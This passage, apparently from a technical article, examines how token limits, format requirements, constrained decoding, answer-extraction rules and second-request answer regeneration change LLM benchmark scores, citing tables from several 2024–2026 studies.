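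Thinking does not always have this effect. In the same study, the reasoning models GPT-5 and o3 gave invalid replies at most 0.04% of the time. A perfect valid-response rate also does not mean that a model can do the task. Llama 3.2 1B, which has no thinking mode, gave no invalid replies but labelled only 5.7% of false claims as false when the prompt had no examples. It had evidently learned to produce the format and answered "true" almost every time.

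### More tokens

The simplest fix is to raise the limit on reply length. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. A valid reply needed an estimate and the lower and upper ends of a 95% interval.

For DeepSeek-Reasoner, they varied the number of tokens the model could use for thinking:

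| Thinking tokens allowed | Invalid replies | Median error of valid estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 88.8% | 5.9% |
| 8,000 | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| 16,000 | 0.0% | 24.2% |

At 2,000 tokens, the model usually spent its whole allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. At 16,000, it answered every question.

The smallest token allowance gave the lowest median error among valid estimates, but that figure comes from only about 45 questions, and Hobor and colleagues explain that the questions a model answered at low effort tended to be easier. Larger allowances let the model answer harder questions too, which raised its median error. This is an extreme case of the selection problem in conditional accuracy, in which changing the token limit alone produced a misleading fourfold difference in error.

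Extra tokens help only if the model was running out of them. About 25% of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies were invalid at every level of reasoning effort. Most invalid replies in the study were refusals or requests for clarification, which a higher token limit does not prevent. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of invalid replies rose from 2% at low effort to 10% at medium.

Results from the smallest Qwen3.5 models also suggest that raising the token limit does not always work. These models rarely finished even with 65,536 tokens, four times DeepSeek-Reasoner's largest thinking allowance. If a model is repeating itself, a higher limit mostly produces more repetition. An evaluator can check this with little extra compute by rerunning only the truncated questions at twice the limit and counting how many get an answer.

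### Asking for the answer after the reasoning

Another repair is to split the task into two requests. The model first reasons in ordinary text until it finishes, and a second request asks for its choice in a fixed form. In an October 2026 study of ecological decisions, this brought the share of usable replies to 96% or more. Evaluators can use the same method on MMLU.

With this method, the model doesn't have to generate a long piece of reasoning between reading the format instruction and following it. The answer also has its own allowance of tokens, which the reasoning can't use up. The second reply can be very short, so most of the extra computation comes from processing the reasoning again.

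Asking for the answer in a second prompt works best when the first reply is complete. If the reasoning reaches a limit, the evaluator can still send the unfinished text back and ask for a choice, which will usually produce a valid label. That label shows what the model would choose after a fixed amount of reasoning, which may differ from the answer it would have reached if it had continued. If the unfinished text is repeating itself, the choice may be little better than a guess.

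The second request also changes what the benchmark measures. A model that can't follow a format instruction after reasoning will score well if the evaluator repeats the instruction at the right moment. This is reasonable for measuring problem-solving, but it hides a weakness that would matter in a program that makes only one request.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

When comparing prompts with and without reasoning, an evaluator has to hold constant either the token limit or the chance that a reply finishes, depending on what they want to know.

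Giving both prompts the same token limit tests which one works better at that limit. Truncated replies should then count against reasoning, because a user with that limit would get them too. But the limit has to be realistic for both prompts, and the ten tokens in Hariprasad's medical test would not have been.

If replies to each prompt have an equal chance to finish, the comparison shows which prompt leads to more correct answers when length is no obstacle. This requires a limit that almost no reply reaches, or a second request after the reasoning. The limits may then be very different. *Hob-VL* gave GLM 4,096 tokens with thinking on and 2,048 with thinking off, but 5.9% of the replies with thinking on were still truncated, so its comparison kept neither the limit nor the chance to finish equal. *ArgGYM* gave all models the same limit, but the smallest had almost no chance to finish within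 it.

Equal limits can also make a change in reply length look like a change in ability. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B on newly generated problems of the same kinds and gave no reward for truncated replies. They then tested it on other benchmarks before and after this training:

| Benchmark | Truncated before | Truncated after | Gain on all questions | Gain where neither version was truncated |
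|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 6.6% | 1.5% | 5.4 points | 1.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.5% | 6.6% | 5.3 points | 2.1 points |
| BBEH (varied reasoning) | 11.6% | 7.1% | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |

More than half of each gain disappears when the comparison includes only questions that both versions finished answering. For GPQA Diamond and BBEH, the remaining gain is small enough to be due to chance. The trained model became better at finishing within the limit, which is useful, but the evidence that it became better at science is weak.

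This restricted comparison leaves out the questions that took the most tokens, and the training might have helped more or less on those than on the rest. Rerunning them with a higher token limit would resolve this better than deciding whether to count the missing answers as wrong.

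## Forcing or training a model to keep the format

A model can still break the format when given a higher token limit or a second request. An evaluator can instead block invalid tokens as the model generates its response, or train the model until it rarely produces them. Both methods can raise the valid-response rate to nearly 100%, but accuracy does not always rise with it.

### How constrained decoding works

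Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Constrained decoding sets this probability to zero for every token that would break the required format, then scales up the others so that they add up to 1. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give a rule equivalent to

p′(t) ∝ p(t) × v(t)

where p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, and v(t) is 1 if the format allows t at that point and 0 if it does not.

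Suppose that only "yes" or "no" may follow "Answer:". In this invented example, a model reaches that point either at once or after working through the question in writing:

| Next token | At once | At once, constrained | After reasoning | After reasoning, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 12% | 40% | 72% | 90% |
| no | 18% | 60% | 8% | 10% |
| anything else | 70% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The constraint guarantees a label in both cases, but the more likely label is "no" without reasoning and "yes" with it. An evaluator who applies the constraint from the first token gets a direct answer, even if the prompt asks the model to think step by step.

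The constraint has to start after the reasoning to preserve it. Red Hat (2025) describes a feature of vLLM, a program for running language models, that constrains only part of a reply. Another way is to require JSON with a free-text "reasoning" field, which must come before the "answer" field.

Constrained decoding checks one token at a time, which can distort the choice between longer labels. Suppose the allowed labels are "lower" and "no difference". Without the constraint, the model starts with "lower" 10% of the time and with "no" 50% of the time, but it follows "no" with "difference" only 2% of the time and nearly always writes "no conclusion is possible" instead. As a complete reply, "lower" is therefore ten times as likely as "no difference". The constraint allows "no" as a first token and then forces "difference" to follow, so the result is "no difference" in five replies out of six.

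Constrained decoding also doesn't prevent truncation, which leaves the JSON unfinished and invalid.

### Three small models and a JSON requirement

*When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, which are school-level word problems. Each reply had to be a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field. The first results column in the table shows the percentage of replies with a correct answer in any form. The other results columns show the percentage that were both correct and valid JSON.

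| Model | Plain prompt, any form | Plain prompt | JSON requested | Constrained | Prompt and constrained | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9 | 0.0 | 44.4 | 52.5 | 19.6 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.1 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 32.8 | 46.9 | 85.8 |

The plain prompt contained only the problem, with no formatting instructions, so the zeros for that prompt don't mean the models failed to follow an instruction to write JSON. Galeone and colleagues call the result a "systematic format failure", but it shows only that models don't produce JSON by default.

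Gemma's zero with the second prompt is a real failure, because that prompt did ask for a JSON object. Gemma wrote one every time but wrapped it in code fences, so the parser rejected it. A more lenient parser found correct answers in 88.4% of these replies, slightly more than the optimized prompt achieved. Removing the fences before parsing would probably have solved the problem without changing the model or prompt. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also used code fences and scored zero, although 95.7% of its answers were correct.

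The optimized prompts came from the AloLab system. Three times in each run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the small model's replies, looked for recurring errors and rewrote the prompt. For Gemma, the first rewrite included an instruction to output only raw JSON without code marks, and the score on the validation questions rose from zero to about 80%. The method depends on having a strong model rewrite the prompts. When the weaker Claude 3 Haiku did it, Llama's average fell to 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%.

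Constrained decoding did worse than the optimized prompts for every model, and worse than simply asking for JSON for Qwen. Replies also took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as with the plain prompt. More than half of Gemma's replies under the constraint alone were exact duplicates.

These results are a poor test of constrained decoding, however, because neither constrained set-up included instructions about the format. One had no instructions at all, and the other used a version of the second prompt without its format directions. Lee and colleagues left constrained decoding without format instructions out of their own experiments because it "produces incoherent output".

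On MATH, a set of competition problems, the prompt that asked for JSON gave an accuracy of 8.5% for Llama and zero for the other two models. The optimized prompts averaged 34% to 40%. Backslashes caused much of the trouble, because they begin commands in LaTeX, the usual notation for mathematics, but have a special meaning in JSON. Only 47.4% of Llama's replies were valid JSON, and 18% of those were correct. When a rewritten prompt asked for plain notation such as "3/4", 77.9% were valid and half of those were correct.

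Backslashes may also have damaged some of the valid replies. JSON reads `\f` as a page break, so a parser accepts the fraction `\frac{1}{2}` but returns a page break followed by `rac{1}{2}`. The reply counts as valid, but its answer no longer matches the reference. Galeone and colleagues say that `\t` makes the parser reject the object, but JSON allows it as the code for a tab.

Even their measure of accuracy regardless of format seems to depend on format. On that measure, Llama scored 4.1% on MATH with the plain prompt, about a tenth of its score with the optimized one. A prompt about notation is unlikely to make a model ten times better at mathematics, so the lenient parser probably missed many correct answers.

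### Does valid output restore accuracy?

Lee and colleagues tested constrained decoding with prompts that described the format. They gave six open models competition mathematics, advanced science questions and logic puzzles, and compared free text with four formats: JSON, XML (which marks fields with tags), Markdown and LaTeX. They counted a correct answer whether or not its format was valid. These are the averages in percent for the three models with up to 8 billion parameters whose sizes appear in their names, and for all six:

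| Model | Free text, accuracy | Format requested, valid | Format requested, accuracy | Constrained, valid | Constrained, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | 36.1 | 39.5 | 86.1 | 38.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | 39.3 | 64.2 | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | 77.6 | 55.9 | 95.6 | 53.8 |
| All six models | 61.5 | 55.7 | 57.3 | 92.2 | 55.7 |

Constrained decoding made far more replies valid, but accuracy fell slightly and stayed almost 6 points below that of free text. Without constraints, three of the six models gave valid output in 36% to 40% of replies, and the best did so in only 78%. These figures, from the paper's own table, contradict its statement that most models "still produce valid output at high rates" without constraints.

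Lee and colleagues use that statement to argue that unreadable replies did not cause the accuracy losses. Their scoring method supports the argument better, because it searches for the answer even when the format is broken. In mathematics, however, the average loss from requesting a format shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6 when they replaced their extraction program with a language model that compared each answer with the reference. About a third of the original loss had come from correct answers that the program missed.

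For a program that can use only valid replies, the relevant figure is strict accuracy, and there the constraint can help a lot. If V is the valid-response rate and L is accuracy regardless of format, then strict accuracy S lies within these limits:

V + L − 1 ≤ S ≤ V

The lower limit applies when every invalid reply contained a correct answer. S also can't exceed L. With the constraint, OLMo 3 7B's strict accuracy rose from at most 39.3% to at least 52.2% (91.2 + 61.0 − 100), a gain of at least 12.9 points. The limits for SmolLM3 overlap, but if validity and correctness were unrelated, its strict accuracy would have risen from about 14% to 33%.

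Constrained decoding recovers answers that would otherwise be unreadable, but it does not restore the accuracy that models lose when the prompt asks for a format. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell 4.2 points when the prompt asked for a format and another 1.6 when decoding was constrained. Lee and colleagues conclude that the prompt is the main cause and the constraint adds little. This fits SmolLM3, which lost 3.4 points to the request and 1.4 to the constraint. It fits OLMo 3 7B less well, because the constraint caused nearly half of that model's loss. On mathematics in JSON, the constraint roughly doubled SmolLM3's loss, from 11.9 points to 22.8.

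One likely reason for the loss is that models reason less when they have to fill in fields. In 71% of comparisons, the formatted reply was shorter than the free-text reply to the same question. Answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction.

A valid reply may also contain no answer. When a constraint forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem.

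Letting the model answer in free text and then asking for the format in a second request significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. With a single formatted reply, SmolLM3 scored about 10 points below its free-text score on mathematics and 6 below on the puzzles. With two requests, it matched its free-text score on mathematics and beat it by about a point on the puzzles.

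Some models scored well above their free-text results this way, with Qwen3 8B gaining 7 points on the science questions. Copying the answer couldn't produce that gain, so the second request must have either made some answers easier to find or led the model to change them.

### The dispute of 2024

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues popularized the claim that format restrictions harm reasoning. They compared free text with a prompt that asked for a format and with JSON mode, a setting meant to ensure valid JSON. On a task that required joining the last letters of several names, Llama 3 8B scored 70.1% in free text, 28.0% when the prompt asked for JSON and 7.6% in JSON mode.

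GPT-3.5's score fell from 56.7% to 1.8% in JSON mode because it put the answer field before the reasoning field in every reply, so the reasoning came too late to help. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model reasons in JSON.

Broken syntax explains more than half of the loss from using JSON on GSM8K for both Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Haiku, although Tam and colleagues also conclude that unreadable replies were not the main cause of the losses. Their conclusion is right for Llama 3 8B on the letter task, where only 0.15% of its JSON replies were unreadable, but on GSM8K 22.75% were. Llama 3 8B scored 25.8 points lower on GSM8K with JSON than in free text, and having another model repair the syntax recovered 14.5 of those points. Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points, and the repair recovered 44.8.

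Strict formats often helped when the task was to choose from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode when asked to pick a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduced mistakes in selecting one.

Kurt published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, in November 2024 on the blog of .txt, the company that makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines. The company has a commercial interest in the question, but some of the objections are easy to check. One JSON-mode prompt for the letter task instructed the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields, while the free-text prompt specified the layout of the reply.

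Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B, with these results:

| Task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

For the letter task, Kurt used the same prompt with and without the constraint and included an example of the required JSON. The constraint allowed up to 250 characters of reasoning before a four-letter answer. These results are good evidence that a well-designed constraint need not cause a collapse. They are weaker evidence for Kurt's claim that constraints improve performance, since a 4-point difference on the 150 letter questions is only six answers.

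*The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024), an independent test, found that structured output lowered GPT-4o mini's performance on some tasks. The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear.

The 2026 results partly support both sides. Lee and colleagues confirm that asking for a format usually lowers the accuracy of open models, as Tam and colleagues had claimed, but by an average of about 4 points instead of 40. Their results also support Kurt's view that the constraint itself does limited damage, but contradict the claim that it generally helps. Adding examples and a description of the format to the prompt, as Kurt recommends, did not remove the loss. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, so the loss isn't inevitable.

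Galeone and colleagues' constrained scores don't show whether constraints harm reasoning, because their prompts have the fault that Kurt had identified. When the prompt doesn't specify the format, a model will do badly under a constraint either way.

### Perfect tags and no correct answers

Training can teach a small model a format without blocking any tokens. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with a method called CRAFT. The models had to answer questions by combining facts from several documents in a set that included irrelevant ones.

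CRAFT uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A reply earned one point for having all the required tags in order and one for an answer that matched the reference. If the template included reasoning, a larger model judged it and awarded up to one more point for reasoning that was consistent and supported by the documents. If the template had a field for sources, a reply could earn a fourth point for citing the right ones.

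Liu and colleagues trained a separate version of each model for each of five templates. These are the results for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, in percent and averaged over three datasets:

| Fields in the template | Format kept, before training | Format kept, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, sources, reasoning, answer | 0.0 | 25.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
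| Sources, reasoning, answer | 1.1 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Plan, reasoning, answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning, answer | 1.0 | 99.5 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Answer only | 9.0 | 100.0 | 4.1 | 32.4 |

With the reasoning-and-answer template, the model learned the format almost perfectly but answered no questions correctly. With the answer-only template, it learned the format and answered about a third of the questions correctly, so it could answer many of them when it didn't also have to write out its reasoning in the required form.

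Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, but the reward may also have contributed. With the reasoning-and-answer template, a reply could earn two of the three points without a correct answer, and the judge approved the reasoning in 85% to 92% of the trained model's replies. Training the 0.5-billion-parameter model on this template without the judge's points would help separate the two explanations.

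A score of exactly zero is also odd, because the untrained model got a few answers right and some of the questions are yes-or-no, so guesses would sometimes be correct. Perhaps the trained model filled the answer field with text, such as a full sentence, that could never match a short reference answer.

The 3-billion-parameter model had the opposite result with the plan, reasoning and answer template. After training, only 15.6% of its replies kept the full format, but it answered between 32% and 55% of the questions correctly, depending on the dataset. Correct answers evidently still counted when another required part was missing or misplaced. A model's compliance rate therefore doesn't reliably indicate its accuracy.

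### Training gains that come from format

If an untrained model loses points because its format is wrong, training that fixes the format will raise its score even if the model gets no better at the task. This effect may be large for the 1.5-billion-parameter CRAFT model. With the full four-field template, training raised its accuracy on HotpotQA, one of the three datasets, from 10.0% to 46.4%. But the untrained model already scored 35.8% with the simpler answer-only template, so switching templates would have given about 26 of the 36 points without any training.

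By the same comparison, the format effect accounts for about half of the gain on a second dataset and one-third of the gain on the third. These shares are only estimates, because a simpler template also removes the distraction of writing a plan. For the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the gain on two of the three datasets remains even when the untrained model uses its best template.

Conditional accuracy can be calculated more directly from the results in *DICE* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025). They required XML output and counted an answer as correct only if the format was valid, so their score is a strict accuracy. The table compares small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies. Before fine-tuning, the models were given two worked examples in the prompt.

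| Parameters | Valid, before | Valid, after | Strict accuracy, before | Strict accuracy, after | Conditional accuracy, before | Conditional accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10.8% | 98.6% | 2.6% | 25.6% | 24.1% | 26.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 77.4% | 98.8% | 46.0% | 46.4% | 59.4% | 47.0% |
| 3 billion | 92.6% | 99.4% | 75.0% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 63.8% |

The smallest model's strict accuracy rose almost tenfold, by 23.0 points. By the decomposition used earlier for the invented example, 22.0 of those points came from validity and 1.0 from correctness. There is little sign that the model became better at mathematics, though the starting figure is imprecise because it gave very few valid replies before training.

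The 1.5-billion-parameter model's strict score barely changed after training, because better formatting added 11.4 points and less accurate answers took away 11.0. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that training had done nothing. The 3-billion-parameter model had fewer formatting errors to fix, so its score fell by 11.6 points.

The valid replies before training may have come from easier questions, which would make the loss of ability look larger than it was. Even so, the 3-billion-parameter model's strict accuracy fell although more of its replies were valid, so it must have got worse at solving the problems or at writing down the right result.

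### One model to solve and another to format

DICE is a way to avoid this conflict. A large model answers the question in ordinary text, with no format to follow. A small trained model then reads the question and that answer, writes a short analysis and gives a final answer in the required format.

Li, Liao and colleagues created the training examples by having the small model analyse the large model's answers and keeping the analyses that led to the correct result. When the small model got the result wrong, they showed it the right answer and let it try again. They trained the small model on these examples and then used reinforcement learning, with one point for following the format and one for a correct answer.

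On MATH, with two examples in the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model kept the XML format in only 4.8% of replies, while the 3-billion-parameter version kept it in 63.0%. Following a format after difficult reasoning therefore does not simply get easier with size. Sending the larger model its faulty replies and asking it to try again left its rate at 4.8%.

With a DICE formatter of only 0.5 billion parameters, 99.4% of the replies were valid, and strict accuracy on MATH rose from 4.2% to 79.0%. The large model was usually right when it kept the format, so most of this gain probably came from answers it could already find. In a timing test with a 1.5-billion-parameter formatter, the second step added about 20% to the time per question.

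The method also works when the solver is small. A 1.5-billion-parameter formatter raised Llama 3 8B's valid-response rate over five datasets from 94.4% to 99.5%, and its strict accuracy from 54.4% to 60.2%. Better formatting can't explain all of the accuracy gain, because on GSM8K Llama's replies were already 98.8% valid and its strict accuracy still rose by 5.2 points.

Part of the gain may come from letting Llama answer in free text, but the formatter can also change the answer, and its training included correct answers to questions from the same kinds of test. Its corrections are useful in an application that needs as many right answers as possible. In a benchmark, they count toward the solver's score, so measuring the solver alone requires a formatter that only copies the answer.

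## Five extraction rules applied to the same replies

Unlike a DICE formatter, an extraction rule leaves the reply unchanged, but two reasonable rules can still give the same model very different scores.

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee et al., 2025) compares five extraction rules on MMLU. It tests five open reasoning models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training existing 8-billion-parameter models on a larger model's output. Replies were limited to 4,096 tokens, and the scores are strict accuracies.

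These are the five rules:

- Strict match takes whatever follows a set phrase such as "The answer is".
- Flexible extract takes an option letter in round brackets, such as (C).
- Instructed format adds a request to the prompt for a field like `"answer": "C"` and reads the letter from that field.
- Answer-is-correct accepts more phrasings than strict match, such as "C is the answer".
- Last extract takes a capital letter from A to D that stands alone.

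Each rule takes the last match in a reply. Strict match and flexible extract come from lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. Qwen3's developers recommend the instructed format, and Jo and colleagues wrote the remaining two rules as improvements on the harness. The instructed format changes the prompt, so it needs its own set of replies, while the other four rules can share one set.

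### One reply read five ways

Suppose a question asks for the largest of four planets, (A) Mars, (B) Saturn, (C) Jupiter or (D) Venus, and a model replies: "Saturn is huge, so (B) is tempting. But Jupiter is larger, so C is the answer. Option D is much too small."

| Rule | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | no set phrase | no answer |
| Flexible extract | "(B)" | wrong |
| Instructed format | no answer field | no answer |
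| Answer-is-correct | "C is the answer" | right |
| Last extract | the D in "Option D" | wrong |

Any human reader would say the model chose C. Without its last sentence, the reply would still have given that answer, and the last extract rule would also have returned C.

In a real reply that Jo and colleagues print, Qwen3-32B boxed the text of its chosen option but left out the letter. The Last extract rule returned C, which was part of a unit of measurement in that text. The Answer-is-correct rule could not parse the box either and returned a letter from the earlier reasoning.

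### Rankings that depend on the rule

Jo and colleagues describe these rankings on MMLU, with the best model first:

| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Strict match | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B, R1-Qwen3-8B, R1-Llama-8B |
| Flexible extract | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen3-8B |
| Answer-is-correct | Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen3-8B |

Both rules from the harness ranked Qwen3-8B above a model four times its size. The last-extract rule ranked Qwen3-14B first. The instructed-format rule gave the Qwen3 models unimpressive scores and worked especially badly for R1-Llama-8B.

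The last two places in the ranking under the answer-is-correct rule are probably a mistake. In the paper's tables, R1-Qwen3-8B scores 77.6% with that rule, while R1-Llama-8B scores no more than 64.8% with any rule.

On the harder MMLU-Pro, the differences were larger. These are the scores in percent, including those from a rule that the harness provides for this benchmark:

| Rule | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
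|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match | 15.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 6.8 |
| Flexible extract | 47.1 | 47.1 | 47.2 | 41.3 | 38.0 |
| Instructed format | 45.8 | 59.5 | 52.6 | 49.7 | 38.7 |
| Answer-is-correct | 64.2 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Last extract | 62.0 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 45.3 | 42.2 |
| Harness rule for MMLU-Pro | 64.6 | 69.4 | 72.1 | 58.3 | 43.3 |

On GSM8K, R1-Llama-8B scored 69.2% and Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% under the harness's flexible rule. Under the instructed-format rule, R1-Llama-8B scored 54.8% and Qwen3-32B scored 93.5%. Someone choosing between these two models could pick a different one depending on the rule.

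Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated one set of GSM8K replies with Qwen3-8B and scored it with three rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after four hash signs gave 87.87%. The third rule looked for phrases such as "final answer" or a closing equation, and took the last number only if it found neither. It gave 54.59%, because it often picked up an intermediate calculation. Of the 1,319 replies, it marked wrong at least 472 that the last-number rule had marked right.

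A rule's name isn't enough to reproduce a score either. In another experiment, Verma reports a "strict accuracy" of 92.04% for the same model, benchmark and 512-token limit. The difference from 87.87% presumably comes from the rule or the prompt.

### Returning the reasoning to the model

To avoid depending on hand-written rules, Jo and colleagues propose a method called Answer Regeneration:

1. The model reasons and replies as usual.
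2. The evaluator sends the question and the whole reply back to the model, followed by "Answer:", with thinking mode off.
3. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator takes the label that the model rates as most probable at that point. For other questions, the model writes a short answer that a simple rule can read.

On multiple-choice questions, this yields a label every time, even if the reply broke off before reaching a conclusion. The table compares the results on MMLU, in percent, with those of the best rule for each model:

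| Model | Best rule | Score with best rule | Answer Regeneration | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Answer-is-correct | 82.1 | 87.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer-is-correct | 83.8 | 85.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Last extract | 82.1 | 83.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | Flexible extract | 64.8 | 68.8 | 4.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | Answer-is-correct | 77.6 | 80.7 | 3.1 |

The three Qwen3 models now rank by size. Jo and colleagues take this as a sign that the new scores reflect ability more accurately. That is plausible, but an evaluator testing whether the larger model is better can't choose a scoring method by whether it produces the expected ranking.

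For a more direct test, they took 300 replies from three of the models, all cases where the rule and the second call gave different answers, and judged by hand which answer the reasoning had reached. Answer Regeneration matched their judgments far more often than the rules did. But they reported no results for replies that reached no definite answer or gave several labels, where a second call is most likely to supply an answer of its own.

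The gains were uneven on other benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, Answer Regeneration beat the harness's own rule by 7.4 points for Qwen3-8B and by 0.3 for R1-Llama-8B. On GSM8K, it scored 91.1% for Qwen3-8B, slightly below answer-is-correct at 91.9%.

Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the second call requires more computation and that comparing label probabilities can miss variants such as a letter in bold. They tested only open reasoning models, and they say the method lacks technical novelty.

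The idea goes back to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which popularized "Let's think step by step" and used two prompts for every question. The first drew out the reasoning. The second repeated the question and the reasoning and added a phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The extraction rule then took the first capital letter or number from the short continuation, so "probably 375 and 376" became 375.

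The closing phrase could change whether reasoning appeared to help. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, with a phrase fitted to the answer format, the score rose from 12.7% without reasoning to 54.8% with it. With the plain phrase "The answer is", it fell from 54.3% to 52.3%. By the calculation used earlier for scores below chance, the 12.7% score suggests that about three quarters of the replies were invalid.

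### Reading the old answer or producing a new one

A second call gives the model another chance to solve the problem. If the model solves it on that call, the original reply gets credit for an answer it never contained. Jo and colleagues concede that a regenerated answer sometimes differs from one stated explicitly in the reply.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, measured how easily this happens. They gave three large models a question together with the reasoning they had written for it earlier. In free generation, the model could continue in any way. In retrieval mode, it had to complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is". They then repeated both tests with the reasoning removed. These are the accuracies in percent on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems with 10 samples of reasoning for each:

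| Model | Parameters | Free, with reasoning | Retrieval, with reasoning | Free, no reasoning | Retrieval, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | 32 billion | 78.0 | 78.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 91.3 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 88.0 | 88.7 | 46.3 | 0.0 |

When the reasoning was complete, the two modes gave almost the same score. Without the reasoning, OLMo and DeepSeek solved many problems from scratch in free generation and none in retrieval mode. An evaluator who lets the model write freely in the second call may therefore be scoring a new attempt at the problem, especially if the first reply was cut off.

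Jo and colleagues' "Answer:" prompt is similar to the retrieval prompt, which leaves little room for new reasoning. But a model can pick a letter without reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option advanced science questions, the three models scored between 36% and 47% in retrieval mode with no reasoning, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Retrieval can also involve inferring an answer that isn't stated. When Chen and colleagues blanked out every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS's reasoning on AIME, the model still gave that answer 73.3% of the time, evidently by working it out from the surrounding calculations.

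Jo and colleagues' data suggest that most of their gain comes from better reading. They had other models perform the second call, including some far too weak to answer most MMLU questions alone. Qwen3-32B scored 86.9% when Gemma 3 1B read its reasoning, keeping 4.8 of the 5 points it had gained by reading its own. But when Qwen3-8B read R1-Llama-8B's reasoning, the score rose from 68.8% to 72.5%, and some of that increase may come from Qwen3-8B answering questions itself. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both calls, which prevents a stronger model from helping but still lets the original model change its answer.

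Another safeguard is to withhold the question from the model that extracts the answer. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that includes yes-or-no questions about grammar, first checks whether a reply begins with "yes" or "no". If it doesn't, Claude Haiku 4.5 classifies it as one or the other from the reply alone. Fewer than 2% of replies needed this step, and a manual review of about 50 cases per language found no errors. The method is harder to apply to lettered options, because a model can't match "Jupiter" to option C without the list of options.

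*Beyond the greenwash* (2026), the study of ecological decisions, used a second request to recover missing answers. It records how it obtained each answer, so readers can see how much of a score depends on these follow-up requests.

### A rule and a second request on small models

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared a rule with a second request on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompts contained worked GSM8K solutions, which end with four hash signs and a number. The rule looked for that marker in the reply. The alternative was to ask the model to return only its final answer as a number. Both methods used the same solutions. The table gives accuracy, with the share of invalid answers in brackets, in percent:

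| Model | Worked examples | Rule | Second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 3.0 (96.5) | 86.9 (0.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 52.8 (39.9) | 87.6 (0.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 81.1 (4.6) | 84.5 (0.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 10.6 (87.3) | 78.0 (0.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 72.9 (10.0) | 80.2 (0.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 78.8 (1.0) | 79.3 (0.1) |
| Mathstral 7B | 1 | 60.8 (17.3) | 72.2 (0.6) |
| Mathstral 7B | 4 | 72.0 (1.0) | 72.1 (0.5) |

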